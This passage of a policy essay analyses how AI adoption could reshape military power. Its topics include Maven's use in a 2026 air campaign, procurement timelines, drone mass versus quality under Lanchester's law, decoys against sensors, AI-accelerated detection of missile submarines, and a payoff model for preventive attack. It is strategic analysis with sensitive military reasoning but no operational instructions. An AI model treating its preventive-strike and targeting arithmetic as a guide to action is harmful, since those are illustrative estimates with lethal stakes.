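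Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, puts more weight on the wider economy. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* compares AI with electricity. Britain was a leader in military electrification. Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for it to fully exploit military electrification. In a later book, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, Ding argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that could spread a technology broadly, whether or not they had invented it. A planner who accepts this would look at how widely a country's companies use AI as well as at its defence projects. The theory is less useful for estimating how fast a single application will be adopted, because a small team with good suppliers can move much faster than its national economy.

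Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories around 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article on economic historian Paul David's work on factory electrification. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of manufacturing power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

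Before the 1920s, most factory owners had steam- or water-powered plants that still worked, and it did not pay to replace them. Many added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, with each section driving a group of machines. The larger gains came from new factories with a motor on every machine. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could build on a single storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

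A headquarters that gives every staff officer a chatbot but keeps the same briefings and approvals is much like a factory that fitted electric motors to its old shafts. Warships and aircraft with decades of service left are like the old plants, because they are still too useful to scrap. But the technology was only part of the reason factories took so long to change. David and Wright attribute the eventual change partly to cheaper electricity and more expensive labour, since hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. A war or a recruiting crisis could similarly speed up military adoption.

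These theories rest on a few famous cases, so they cannot reliably predict how many years adoption will take. They are more useful for identifying which parts of adoption are likely to be slow.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Electrification is a poor guide to the speed of adoption if capable AI helps with its own installation, as some forecasters in the review by Sarma and colleagues expect. A model can write the software that connects it to an old database, clean the data, draft tests and teach its users.

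There are early signs of this. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI models, includes a tool for making agents, and Stanley reported that it had deployed more than 60,000 of them by May 2026. He did not say how many do useful work.

Steps that depend on permission or agreement are harder to speed up. A model can draft a security assessment in minutes, but an official still has to accept responsibility for it. If two generals disagree about which of them should lose staff, a model can't make them agree.

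Commercial software shows a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. One possible explanation is that coding is only part of the work behind a release. For example, if a release takes 100 days, 36 of them spent coding, then making coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) cuts the coding to 13 days and the total to 77. The team can then complete about 30% more releases a year.

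As with the automation of AI research, the overall gain depends on how much of the remaining work AI can take over. Armed forces probably have more work that requires a person to take responsibility than software companies do, because they deal with secrets and lethal force.

### Military use in 2026

The fastest large example is the US military's use of Maven, now a planning and targeting system built by Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American air campaign against Iran. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89% from one month to the next.

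A military headquarters has therefore already used a commercial frontier model heavily in a war, but how much the model contributed is less clear. The number of targets measures only volume, and the 2003 comparison also reflects differences in aircraft, munitions and plans. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor, 2026). On the first day, strikes killed at least 175 people at a school beside an Iranian military base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. It is unclear from public evidence whether AI contributed to the school strike.

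Maven also took a long time to reach this point. Stanley called it a "seven-year journey" from 2017, and nearly nine years had passed by the time of the war. Claude did not exist when the programme began, but once Maven had networks, data and experienced users, it could adopt a new model far faster than a headquarters starting from nothing. Maven is still spreading. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that every US combatant command uses it and that the Pentagon is finding new uses in logistics and budgeting. Its roughly 50,000 users in May were still less than 2% of the more than three million people Stanley wants to reach.

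GenAI.mil had reached 1.2 million users by then, or about 40% of the same three million. It had trained just over 30,000 people, about one for every 40 users. The user total is weak evidence that working habits have changed, although a chatbot may need little formal training. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Pentagon mandated the platform's use, so the total partly measures compliance. A task force now places technical experts in operational units to help those units change how they work.

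NATO moved quickly with its own version of Maven. It awarded the contract six months after outlining its requirements, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*, and completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform*. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), published in August, reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. That was about 21 months after NATO outlined its requirements.

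The word "technical" matters because the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command and had permission to run on the alliance's classified network, but the command had not yet introduced it at all its subordinate headquarters. In March the deputy commander of one of them, in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". His headquarters was due to start installing it in April or May. About 550 people had used Maven in exercises at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

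Support for adoption across the whole American force looks much weaker. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found staffing and coordination problems at the Pentagon office responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO report by the news site Bot Mutiny, the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the tools for responsible use were not available on classified systems.

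Weak oversight could speed adoption by removing obstacles. The Pentagon's 2022 plan took the opposite view, that trust speeds adoption by overcoming hesitation. Kane and Chaudhry agree, arguing that troops learn to bypass systems they do not trust. Both effects are plausible. A force with little oversight might install software sooner but take longer to use it routinely, or abandon it after a serious failure.

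A missed deadline is more direct evidence of delay. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The department also set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that it had missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

### Access as a separate uncertainty

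Armed forces can lose access to an AI model they have already adopted. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reported that President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Central Command still used Claude against Iran, and Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reported that Claude would stay in Maven until the military found a replacement.

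The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts have disagreed about whether the government could do so. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

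Whoever wins, the dispute shows that military access to AI models depends on more than quality and price. A supplier can set conditions the military will not accept, a government can ban a supplier its own forces rely on, and a court can change the situation again months later. Allied forces that use American models are exposed to decisions by both the company and the US government.

Using several suppliers reduces this risk. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. NATO's Maven can run any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral. But more suppliers mean more testing. If eight companies each released two major models a year, testers would receive a new one every 23 days on average. To spend the full 30 days on each, they would have to test more than one at a time.

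### A worked estimate for one application

Suppose an army wants AI to plan the supply of fuel, ammunition and spare parts for one division. Adoption is complete when the division's staff use the system routinely and have reorganised their work around it. The durations below are illustrative. A real estimate would draw on the army's records and the people responsible for each step.

| Step | Short (months) | Long (months) | What could make it long |
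|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | 2 | 12 | Dispute over conditions of use |
| Secure network and data | 3 | 30 | No suitable network, or incompatible supply records |
| Testing | 1 | 12 | Too few testers, or failures that need fixing |
| Training | 3 | 12 | Few instructors or exercises |
| Doctrine | 6 | 24 | Disagreement over who may approve a plan |
| Organisation | 6 | 48 | Resistance to changing jobs and units |
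| Total, one step after another | 21 | 138 | |

The total ranges from 21 months to 138 months (eleven and a half years). In the long case, reorganisation matters most because it takes 48 months. Halving that time would save two years, compared with six months for halving the time for testing. A better model would make little difference unless it also made reorganisation easier.

Some steps can overlap. Suppose the army writes doctrine while it prepares the network and tests the system, and starts training once all three are finished. In the short case, the network and testing take four months and doctrine takes six, so the total falls from 21 months to 17. Faster testing would save no time, because training would still wait for the doctrine. In the long case, the network and testing take 42 months and doctrine only 24. The total falls to 114 months, or nine and a half years, and preparing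 the network faster would reduce it further.

The shortest and longest totals need care because they assume that every step goes well or that every step goes badly. If each of the six steps were equally likely to be short or long, independently of the others, the chance of all six being long would be 1 in 64. Real delays tend to share causes, such as a budget cut or a commander who opposes the project, so the true chance is probably higher. The planner should ask what could delay several steps at once before dismissing the longest total as unlikely.

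The table also assumes that the division keeps access to its model. If it lost access, it would have to repeat the steps of finding and testing a model, which would add 3 to 24 months, plus any retraining. The estimate should treat such a loss as a separate case, because it may never happen or may happen more than once.

Even in the short case, the model the army starts with will be old by the time the division uses it routinely. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow eightfold in 21 months. The army therefore also needs to buy a system that lets it replace the model, and to estimate how long a replacement would take once everything else is in place.

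## Tracing the knock-on effects on weapons, deterrence and national power

An army might correctly estimate when its staff will rely on AI and still misjudge how its enemies will respond. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) noted that much earlier research on AI had dealt with battlefield tactics or non-military topics. They studied effects on whole states, and one of their main findings was that those effects are deeply uncertain. Planners can't remove that uncertainty, but they can work through the likely consequences in order and record which ones evidence supports.

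### A procedure for tracing effects

The planner starts with one military use of AI that is specific enough to observe, such as software that finds tanks in satellite images. "AI transforms intelligence" is too vague. The planner then asks what that use makes cheaper or newly possible, and how opponents, allies and the economy would adjust. Each adjustment makes something else cheaper or more valuable, so the planner repeats the questions and marks the point where the evidence runs out. Effects predicted beyond that point are worth watching for but are a poor reason to buy a weapon.

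Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described the start of one such chain of knock-on effects after a visit to Ukraine. Both sides used drones heavily, but people piloted most of them remotely. These drones were useless without a radio link, so both sides turned to jamming the links.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first use? | Remotely piloted attack drones | Observed in Ukraine |
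| What does it make cheaper? | Accurate strikes on single targets | Observed |
| How do opponents adjust? | They jam the radio link | Observed |
| What does jamming make more valuable? | Software that steers the drone without a link | Follows from the jamming |
| How does the economy adjust? | Makers of small chips and cameras become important arms suppliers | Plausible, but depends on how much computing each drone needs |
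| How do allies adjust? | They pool their supplies of these parts | Speculation |

It helps to list more than one possible adjustment at each step, because each has different consequences. An opponent could also shoot the drones down or attack their pilots. A long chain is a weak forecast even when every link looks likely, because five links with an 80% chance each give only about a 33% chance for the whole chain.

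Planners can easily skip the last step, from military activity to victory. US forces struck thousands of targets in Iran with AI's help, but in an opinion essay, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) judged that strategic air power had failed there. Whether or not he is right, hitting more targets is not evidence of a better political result.

### Quantity against quality

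The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It calls its findings a preliminary assessment, so the directions of change it describes are best read as hypotheses. Overall, it advises American forces to look for ways to use AI in "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

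In the first contest they expect AI to favour quantity, but the United States has long been moving away from it. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighter aircraft in fiscal year 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985. An Air Force secretary estimated that the next crewed fighter would cost $300 million.

The argument for quantity relies on Lanchester's square law, named after the British engineer who devised it around the time of the First World War. Under the law, a force's strength equals the rate at which each unit destroys enemy units, multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Suppose 300 cheap drones fight 100 better ones, and each cheap drone destroys 0.01 opponents a minute. In the first minute the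 cheap force destroys three of the better drones, or 3% of them. To destroy 3% of the cheap force in the same minute, the better drones have to destroy nine, or 0.09 each, which is nine times the rate of a cheap drone.

Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and a and b the rates at which one unit on each side destroys opponents. Then dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The 100 better drones draw if they are exactly nine times as effective (9 × 100² = 1 × 300²) and lose if they are any less effective. If they were four times as effective, the 300 cheap drones would destroy them all and have about 224 left, the square root of 300² − 4 × 100².

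*The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, ScienceBlog's summary of the RAND report, describes RAND's example of 300 excellent aircraft fighting 950 simpler ones. With a nine-to-one advantage in quality, the 300 have a strength of 810,000 against 902,500, so they lose, and about 300 of the simpler aircraft survive. The nine-to-one figure comes from Germany's Me 262 jet, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The RAND analysts suggest that this is about as large an advantage as anyone can expect against a capable enemy. One pair of wartime aircraft is thin support for that limit, and the conclusion depends on it, because the 300 would win with an advantage of slightly more than ten to one.

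AI changes the cost of this trade. A robotic aircraft needs no life support or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years, much as it stores missiles. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A robotic force three times as large would then cost 64% as much (3 ÷ 4.7). For the same money, an air force could buy 4.7 robots per jet, and each jet would have to be 22 times as effective as a robot (4.7²) to compensate.

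The purchase price, however, leaves out the cost of support. Mitchell Forum's *Cost per Effect* (2026), from an institute that promotes air power, argues that a seemingly cheap weapon may need tankers, forward bases and fighter escorts before it achieves anything. Suppose a robot costs 1 unit and needs 1.5 units of support, while a crewed jet costs 4.7 and needs 1. With these invented support costs, the number of robots per jet would fall from 4.7 to about 2.3, and a jet would have to be only about five times as effective as a robot. The institute has an interest in expensive aircraft, but it is right to count support costs, and they should be counted for both sides' weapons. Adding expensive features to the robots would reduce their advantage in the same way.

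The square law assumes aimed, continuous fire in which every unit can reach an enemy. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that adding units stops helping once they no longer fit in the space available. If units have to fight one at a time, as at a narrow pass, strength rises in proportion to their number, not its square. The 100 better drones would then need to be only three times as effective to match the 300. The law also fails if one side can fire from beyond the other's range, if aircraft run out of missiles after a few shots, or if one side destroys the other's drones on the ground. A planner should therefore work out how many of the cheap systems would actually be in range and firing before applying the law.

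### Hiding against finding

Many people expect AI to make hiding nearly impossible. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, who predicted that hiding would become "far more difficult, if not impossible" as the world filled with sensors. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help those who are hiding too, and think battlefields could become even more confusing.

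They describe "fog of war machines", software that manages deception. It could move decoys around, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic, and deliberately reveal some real forces to confuse the enemy further. According to ScienceBlog, past deceptions often depended on talented amateurs, whereas software could run a deception continuously.

The finder must combine reports from many sensors and work out which of them refer to the same object. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, warned that most of the data would be irrelevant, noisy or false. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the three lists (10! × 10!). Adding ten decoys raises the number to about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Problems of this kind are "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that always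 finds the best answer quickly, and faster computers help only a little.

This protection is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and an attacker can often manage with a good guess. A decoy also has to resemble a real weapon on radar, heat sensors and cameras at once. Suppose an army hides ten missile launchers among 90 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart needs ten missiles for every launcher, but one whose sensors rule out 80 decoys needs only two. The direction RAND expects is plausible where convincing decoys are cheap, but doubtful where they cost nearly as much as the real weapons.

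### Central command, and cyber attack

AI could centralise command, with a single headquarters using excellent models to direct everything, or decentralise it, with small units using their own models to act alone. Burdette and colleagues think armed forces will instead keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. They argue that AI will improve thinking at both levels, but headquarters and front-line units will each still know things the other doesn't.

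CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also favours changing central staffs, though mainly for speed and survival. It argues that AI can shorten some decisions from days to minutes, and that large, centralised staffs are vulnerable to China's plans to disrupt American command networks. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) goes further and suggests that AGI could push war beyond the speed of human thought, which would make the commander's intent, stated in advance, decisive. All of this assumes that communications stay slow or unreliable. If an army had links that nobody could jam, front-line units could send everything they knew to headquarters, and the case for dispersed command would weaken. Jamming in Ukraine suggests that such links are a long way off.

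RAND's analysts expect AI to help cyber defenders eventually. At present, an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. If AI wrote software with far fewer flaws, attackers would have less to exploit. But AI systems also add new targets, and an attacker who took control of the AI guarding a network could reach everything on it.

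Armed forces would be slow to benefit from AI that reduces flaws in new code, because they keep old software for decades. Suppose AI cuts the flaws in new code by 90%, and a navy replaces 5% of its original code each year. After ten years, half the code is still old, and the navy has 55% as many flaws as before (50% + 0.1 × 50%). It could do better by also using AI to repair the old code. Meanwhile, attackers have AI too. Sulmeyer (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber attacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggled to predict the results and to assemble enough experts. AI agents could ease the shortage of experts well before a navy finishes replacing its software. Defenders may therefore come out ahead in the long run but do badly for several years first.

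### Submarines that carry nuclear missiles

Hiding matters most for missile submarines. They give a country a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Three NATO countries and Russia rely heavily on them, and Britain has no other way to deliver nuclear weapons. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) notes that a submarine is usually fairly defenceless once an enemy knows where it is.

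In the submarine example from Pruet and colleagues, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so by 2040 the science would reach the level planners had expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine would deploy around then, in about 2040. The example puts fifty years between that boat's planned retirement and the expected date of the science, which implies that planners expected to retire it in about 2080.

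The problem would begin well before 2040, because five years of tenfold progress would bring science to the level expected for 2080 by 2035. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives 2031 as the scheduled completion date for the first Columbia-class submarine, so even that boat would be only about four years old. Generous, Cook and Pruet describe defence planning as relying on two clocks, one for weapons programmes and one for science, and they expect AI to put the two out of step.

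A tenfold speed-up is a bold assumption, so other values are worth trying. The time undersea sensing would take to reach the level expected for 2080 is the number of years from the starting year to 2080, divided by the speed-up. Adding that to the starting year gives the year it would reach that level.

| Speed-up | If it begins in 2030 | If it begins in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2063 | 2067 |
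| 2 times | 2055 | 2060 |
| 5 times | 2040 | 2048 |
| 10 times | 2035 | 2044 |

Even a doubling of pace from 2030 would leave the last boat with 25 years of service in conditions its designers had not expected. The argument for taking the risk seriously therefore holds for a much smaller speed-up than the one in the example.

Even after a century of scientific progress, an enemy might still be unable to find the submarines, because that progress would include quieter engines and better decoys as well as better sensors. The enemy would also have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and keep them working. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists what a navy needs to threaten these submarines: sensors that stay wherever the boats are likely to operate, data shared quickly enough to direct the search, and confidence that a contact is a missile submarine. It also criticises predictions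 of easy strikes on nuclear forces for assuming that the attacker's sensors work perfectly and that the defender does nothing about them.

A disarming attack works only if the attacker finds every submarine at sea. If four were on patrol and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all four would be 0.9⁴, or 66%. That leaves a one-in-three chance of retaliation by at least one submarine, which should still deter most governments. At 99% per submarine, the chance of finding all four rises to 96%. The chances would probably not be independent, since a breakthrough that exposed one submarine could expose others of the same design.

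The submarines' owner would adjust long before detection became that good. It could keep them in waters it controls, protect them with escorts and decoys, or rely more on other nuclear weapons. Generous and colleagues favour preparing several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses, because even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They acknowledge this could start an arms race. A government that doubted its second-strike force might also feel pressure to act first in a crisis.

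The evidence covers only the early links in this chain. Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of a book on AI and nuclear war, recounts warnings by former officials and scholars that sensors and data analysis may become able to expose submarines and mobile missiles. An earlier study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reached a mostly negative conclusion about finding submarines in the open ocean by detecting antineutrinos, particles that their reactors give off. A February 2026 paper by Pruet and colleagues reopens the subject because detectors have improved. AI has also shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough when they wrote.

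### Whether AI speeds up military science

Some people in industry already say they are aiming for tenfold acceleration. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Because this is a goal and not a measured result, the premise needs other support.

Generous and colleagues offer three cases in which AI outran earlier rates of progress:

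- **Protein structures.** Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins in a regular competition rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, in the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation.** An AI model called FourCastNet reportedly ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. That is between 15 and 16 doublings, which would take about 23 years if computing speed doubled every 18 months.
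- **New materials.** AI found nearly 400,000 stable inorganic compounds, against about 2,500 a year by earlier methods. At the old rate this would have taken 160 years.

These are real achievements, but each is a gain in only one step of research. Once a compound is predicted to be stable, people still have to make it, test it and find a use for it. A faster weather simulation does not speed up the collection of weather data. The paper's three cases are also successes chosen with hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate an average rate for science as a whole. Pruet is an author of both papers, so the second is not fully independent support for the first.

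Sceptics point out that science has become less productive as the number of papers has grown, and that models still have basic weaknesses. Pruet and colleagues also quote two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science down by improving predictions from incorrect theories, which would lead researchers to keep those theories for longer. But Generous and colleagues cite a study which found that important discoveries in materials took more than 50% longer on average when the people who knew the necessary ideas were several human connections apart. A model that has read the literature of every field could shorten that delay.

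AI's cost advantage depends heavily on how expensive it is to check an answer. In another example from Generous and colleagues, six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, take a year to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, at a total cost of $1.44 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. An AI idea could then be nearly five million times less likely to work and still be as good a use of money. If each idea also needed a $100,000 trial at sea, the human idea would cost $1.54 million and the AI idea just over $100,000. The AI idea would then be as good a use of money only if it were no more than about 15 times less likely to work.

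Generous and colleagues include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose answers are easy to check. That seems right for software that searches old sonar recordings, but much less so for a new kind of sensor. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude strengthens the case for rapid progress wherever a computer can check the results. Research as a whole can go ten times faster only if the work that AI cannot speed up originally took less than a tenth of the time. Undersea sensing probably does not meet that condition while it depends on building equipment and testing it in the ocean. A smaller speed-up is more plausible, and the table above shows that it could still matter within the life of the submarines.

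### Computing power, secrets and alliances

If AI does speed up science, the computers that run it become a source of national power. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster, but they do not know the answer. By their rough estimate, the United States had more than five million AI processors, enough to produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written, yet they saw no fundamental change in national power as a result. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning an AI race guarantees no military or economic benefit unless a country knows how it will turn better AI into one.

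The benefit may also come in jumps. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in military planning, which are moves that look attractive to a planner who doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a planner has ten options at each decision and has to check every combination. Looking one decision further ahead then takes ten times as much computing. A side with ten times its opponent's computing can set a trap that the opponent cannot see, but only if there is a trap at exactly that depth. Otherwise it gains very little. To compare countries, Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output each can sustain and how quickly its government could redirect that capacity in an emergency.

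Rivals would adjust to an advantage in computing. They might copy the results. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can extract what they need from the public models on which military systems are based, without breaking into the systems themselves. Rivals might also hide their computers, especially if a treaty limits them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines how an inspector might hear a data centre on the seabed. Its transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, but America's main submarine-detection network monitors a deep ocean channel. Without the host country's cooperation, inspectors would probably need covert sensors within 22 kilometres of its coast. Better undersea sensing would therefore help to verify a treaty as well as threaten submarines, though nobody has yet agreed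 one.

AI may also shorten the time that secrets last. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, such as a weapon's design. AI might infer social secrets from patterns in behaviour and rediscover technological ones through research, without espionage. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outsiders rediscovered and published it. The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, but if AI made research ten times faster, a secret that outsiders would have needed 50 years to rediscover would last only five.

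Governments had unusually long warning of one such threat, quantum codebreaking. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for breaking common codes with a quantum computer, and the American standards agency announced a competition for replacement codes 21 years later, in 2015. If AI discovered a new way to break codes, governments might have far less time to respond, and an enemy that had stored intercepted messages could read them all at once. Such a breakthrough could also be easier to keep secret, since work inside a small data centre may leave nothing for outsiders to see. But Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that intelligence from human spies will continue to matter.

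Alliances often depend on who needs what from whom, and technology can change that. The Haber-Bosch process reduced Germany's need for natural saltpetre to make explosives, and Pruet and colleagues give it as an example of how a discovery can slowly undermine alliances and the balance of power. Researchers are now using AI to look for substitutes for rare earths, metals that many weapons require. If they succeed, the countries that supply those metals will lose some influence, and their partners may have less reason to protect them.

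AI also creates new dependence. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, argues that leadership in AI lets the United States influence the technical standards its allies follow. Common standards make it easier for allies to fight together, but they increase the harm if an ally loses access to American models. Some allies might respond by building their own models at greater cost. Those that rely on American nuclear protection might also doubt it if they thought an enemy could find American submarines, and a few might consider acquiring their own nuclear weapons. That last step is speculative because it depends on a breakthrough in detection that nobody has demonstrated and on political choices that research on sensors can't predict.

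## Allowing for rivals who face the same uncertainty

Defence planners, like engineers designing a sea wall, don't know how severe the threat will be, but a defence plan, unlike a sea wall, can change the threat. If a navy announces that it will rely on a few very quiet submarines, its rival can spend more on finding them. The rival reads the same AI forecasts as the navy, hides part of its own progress and tries to guess what the navy believes. A plan therefore has to allow for other governments' beliefs about AI as well as for AI itself.

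Those beliefs are hard to discover. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, cites Volt Typhoon as an example of successful concealment. This Chinese hacking operation had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when it was discovered in 2023. Secrecy also keeps analysts from knowing everything their own side knows, and a step that one government considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Governments may not even know what their own companies can do with AI. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the companies that build AI models hold most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses.

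### Gradual, abrupt and narrow progress

Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. In the gradual case, AI improves gently as a country puts more resources into it. In the abrupt case, capability jumps at some threshold, and the first country to cross it may gain a decisive advantage.

They then imagine two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or sign an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If progress is gradual, the weaker country loses by attacking and can accept the result of waiting. If progress is abrupt, waiting may leave it worse off than a war would. The leader wants to protect its lead in both cases, because AI is useful even to a country with no enemies. The weaker country can therefore infer little from the leader's behaviour about which kind of progress the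 leader expects.

Pruet and colleagues describe a case between the two, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary ability in narrow fields such as cybersecurity. The danger of a spike depends on the field. A rival would have little reason to attack over a sudden lead in designing medicines, but might have reason to attack over one in detecting submarines. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes a system so good at finding weaknesses in enemy networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike". The weaker country might also have the spike and use it against the leader's data centres. So far, though, models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, the country that crosses one threshold first will probably cross many of them first.

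### How belief drives the choice

The weaker country has to choose before it knows which case it is in. The table gives its losses in invented units.

| Choice | Loss if progress is gradual | Loss if progress is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 100 |
| Attack | 40 | 40 |

Let p be the probability that its government gives to the abrupt case. The expected loss from waiting is 10(1 − p) + 100p, or 10 + 90p, and the loss from attacking is 40, so attacking looks better whenever p is above one-third. A government that puts p at 20% expects to lose 28 by waiting, so it waits. One that puts p at 50% expects to lose 55, so it attacks. The two governments could have identical forces and rivals and differ only in which forecasters they trust. If progress turns out to be gradual, the second government loses 40 by attacking, when it would have lost 10 by waiting.

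Refusing to guess at p does not help. A government could instead choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is a sensible rule for designing a sea wall. Here, that rule also leads it to attack and start a war, because it could lose 100 by waiting but never more than 40 by attacking.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined the pressures towards such an attack in more detail. The newsletter Import AI highlights their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring large, rapid and lasting gains to whoever gets it first. According to a summary of the research in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unknown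 size and date.

The leader can change these numbers. Suppose it protects and disperses its data centres so that an attack has only a 50% chance of working, and a failed attack leaves the weaker country 40 worse off than if it had waited. By attacking, the weaker country then loses 45 on average in the gradual case and 90 in the abrupt case, so attacking looks better only if p is above 78%. Alternatively, the leader could make waiting less frightening with a credible promise of restraint. If the promise cut the loss of 100 to 30, waiting would be the better choice at any value of p.

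The table leaves out the option to wait and reassess. A government that expects to see a threshold coming has less reason to attack today, and Pruet and colleagues likewise argue that believing there is time to respond is stabilising. The table also treats each country as a single decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes that as somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions.

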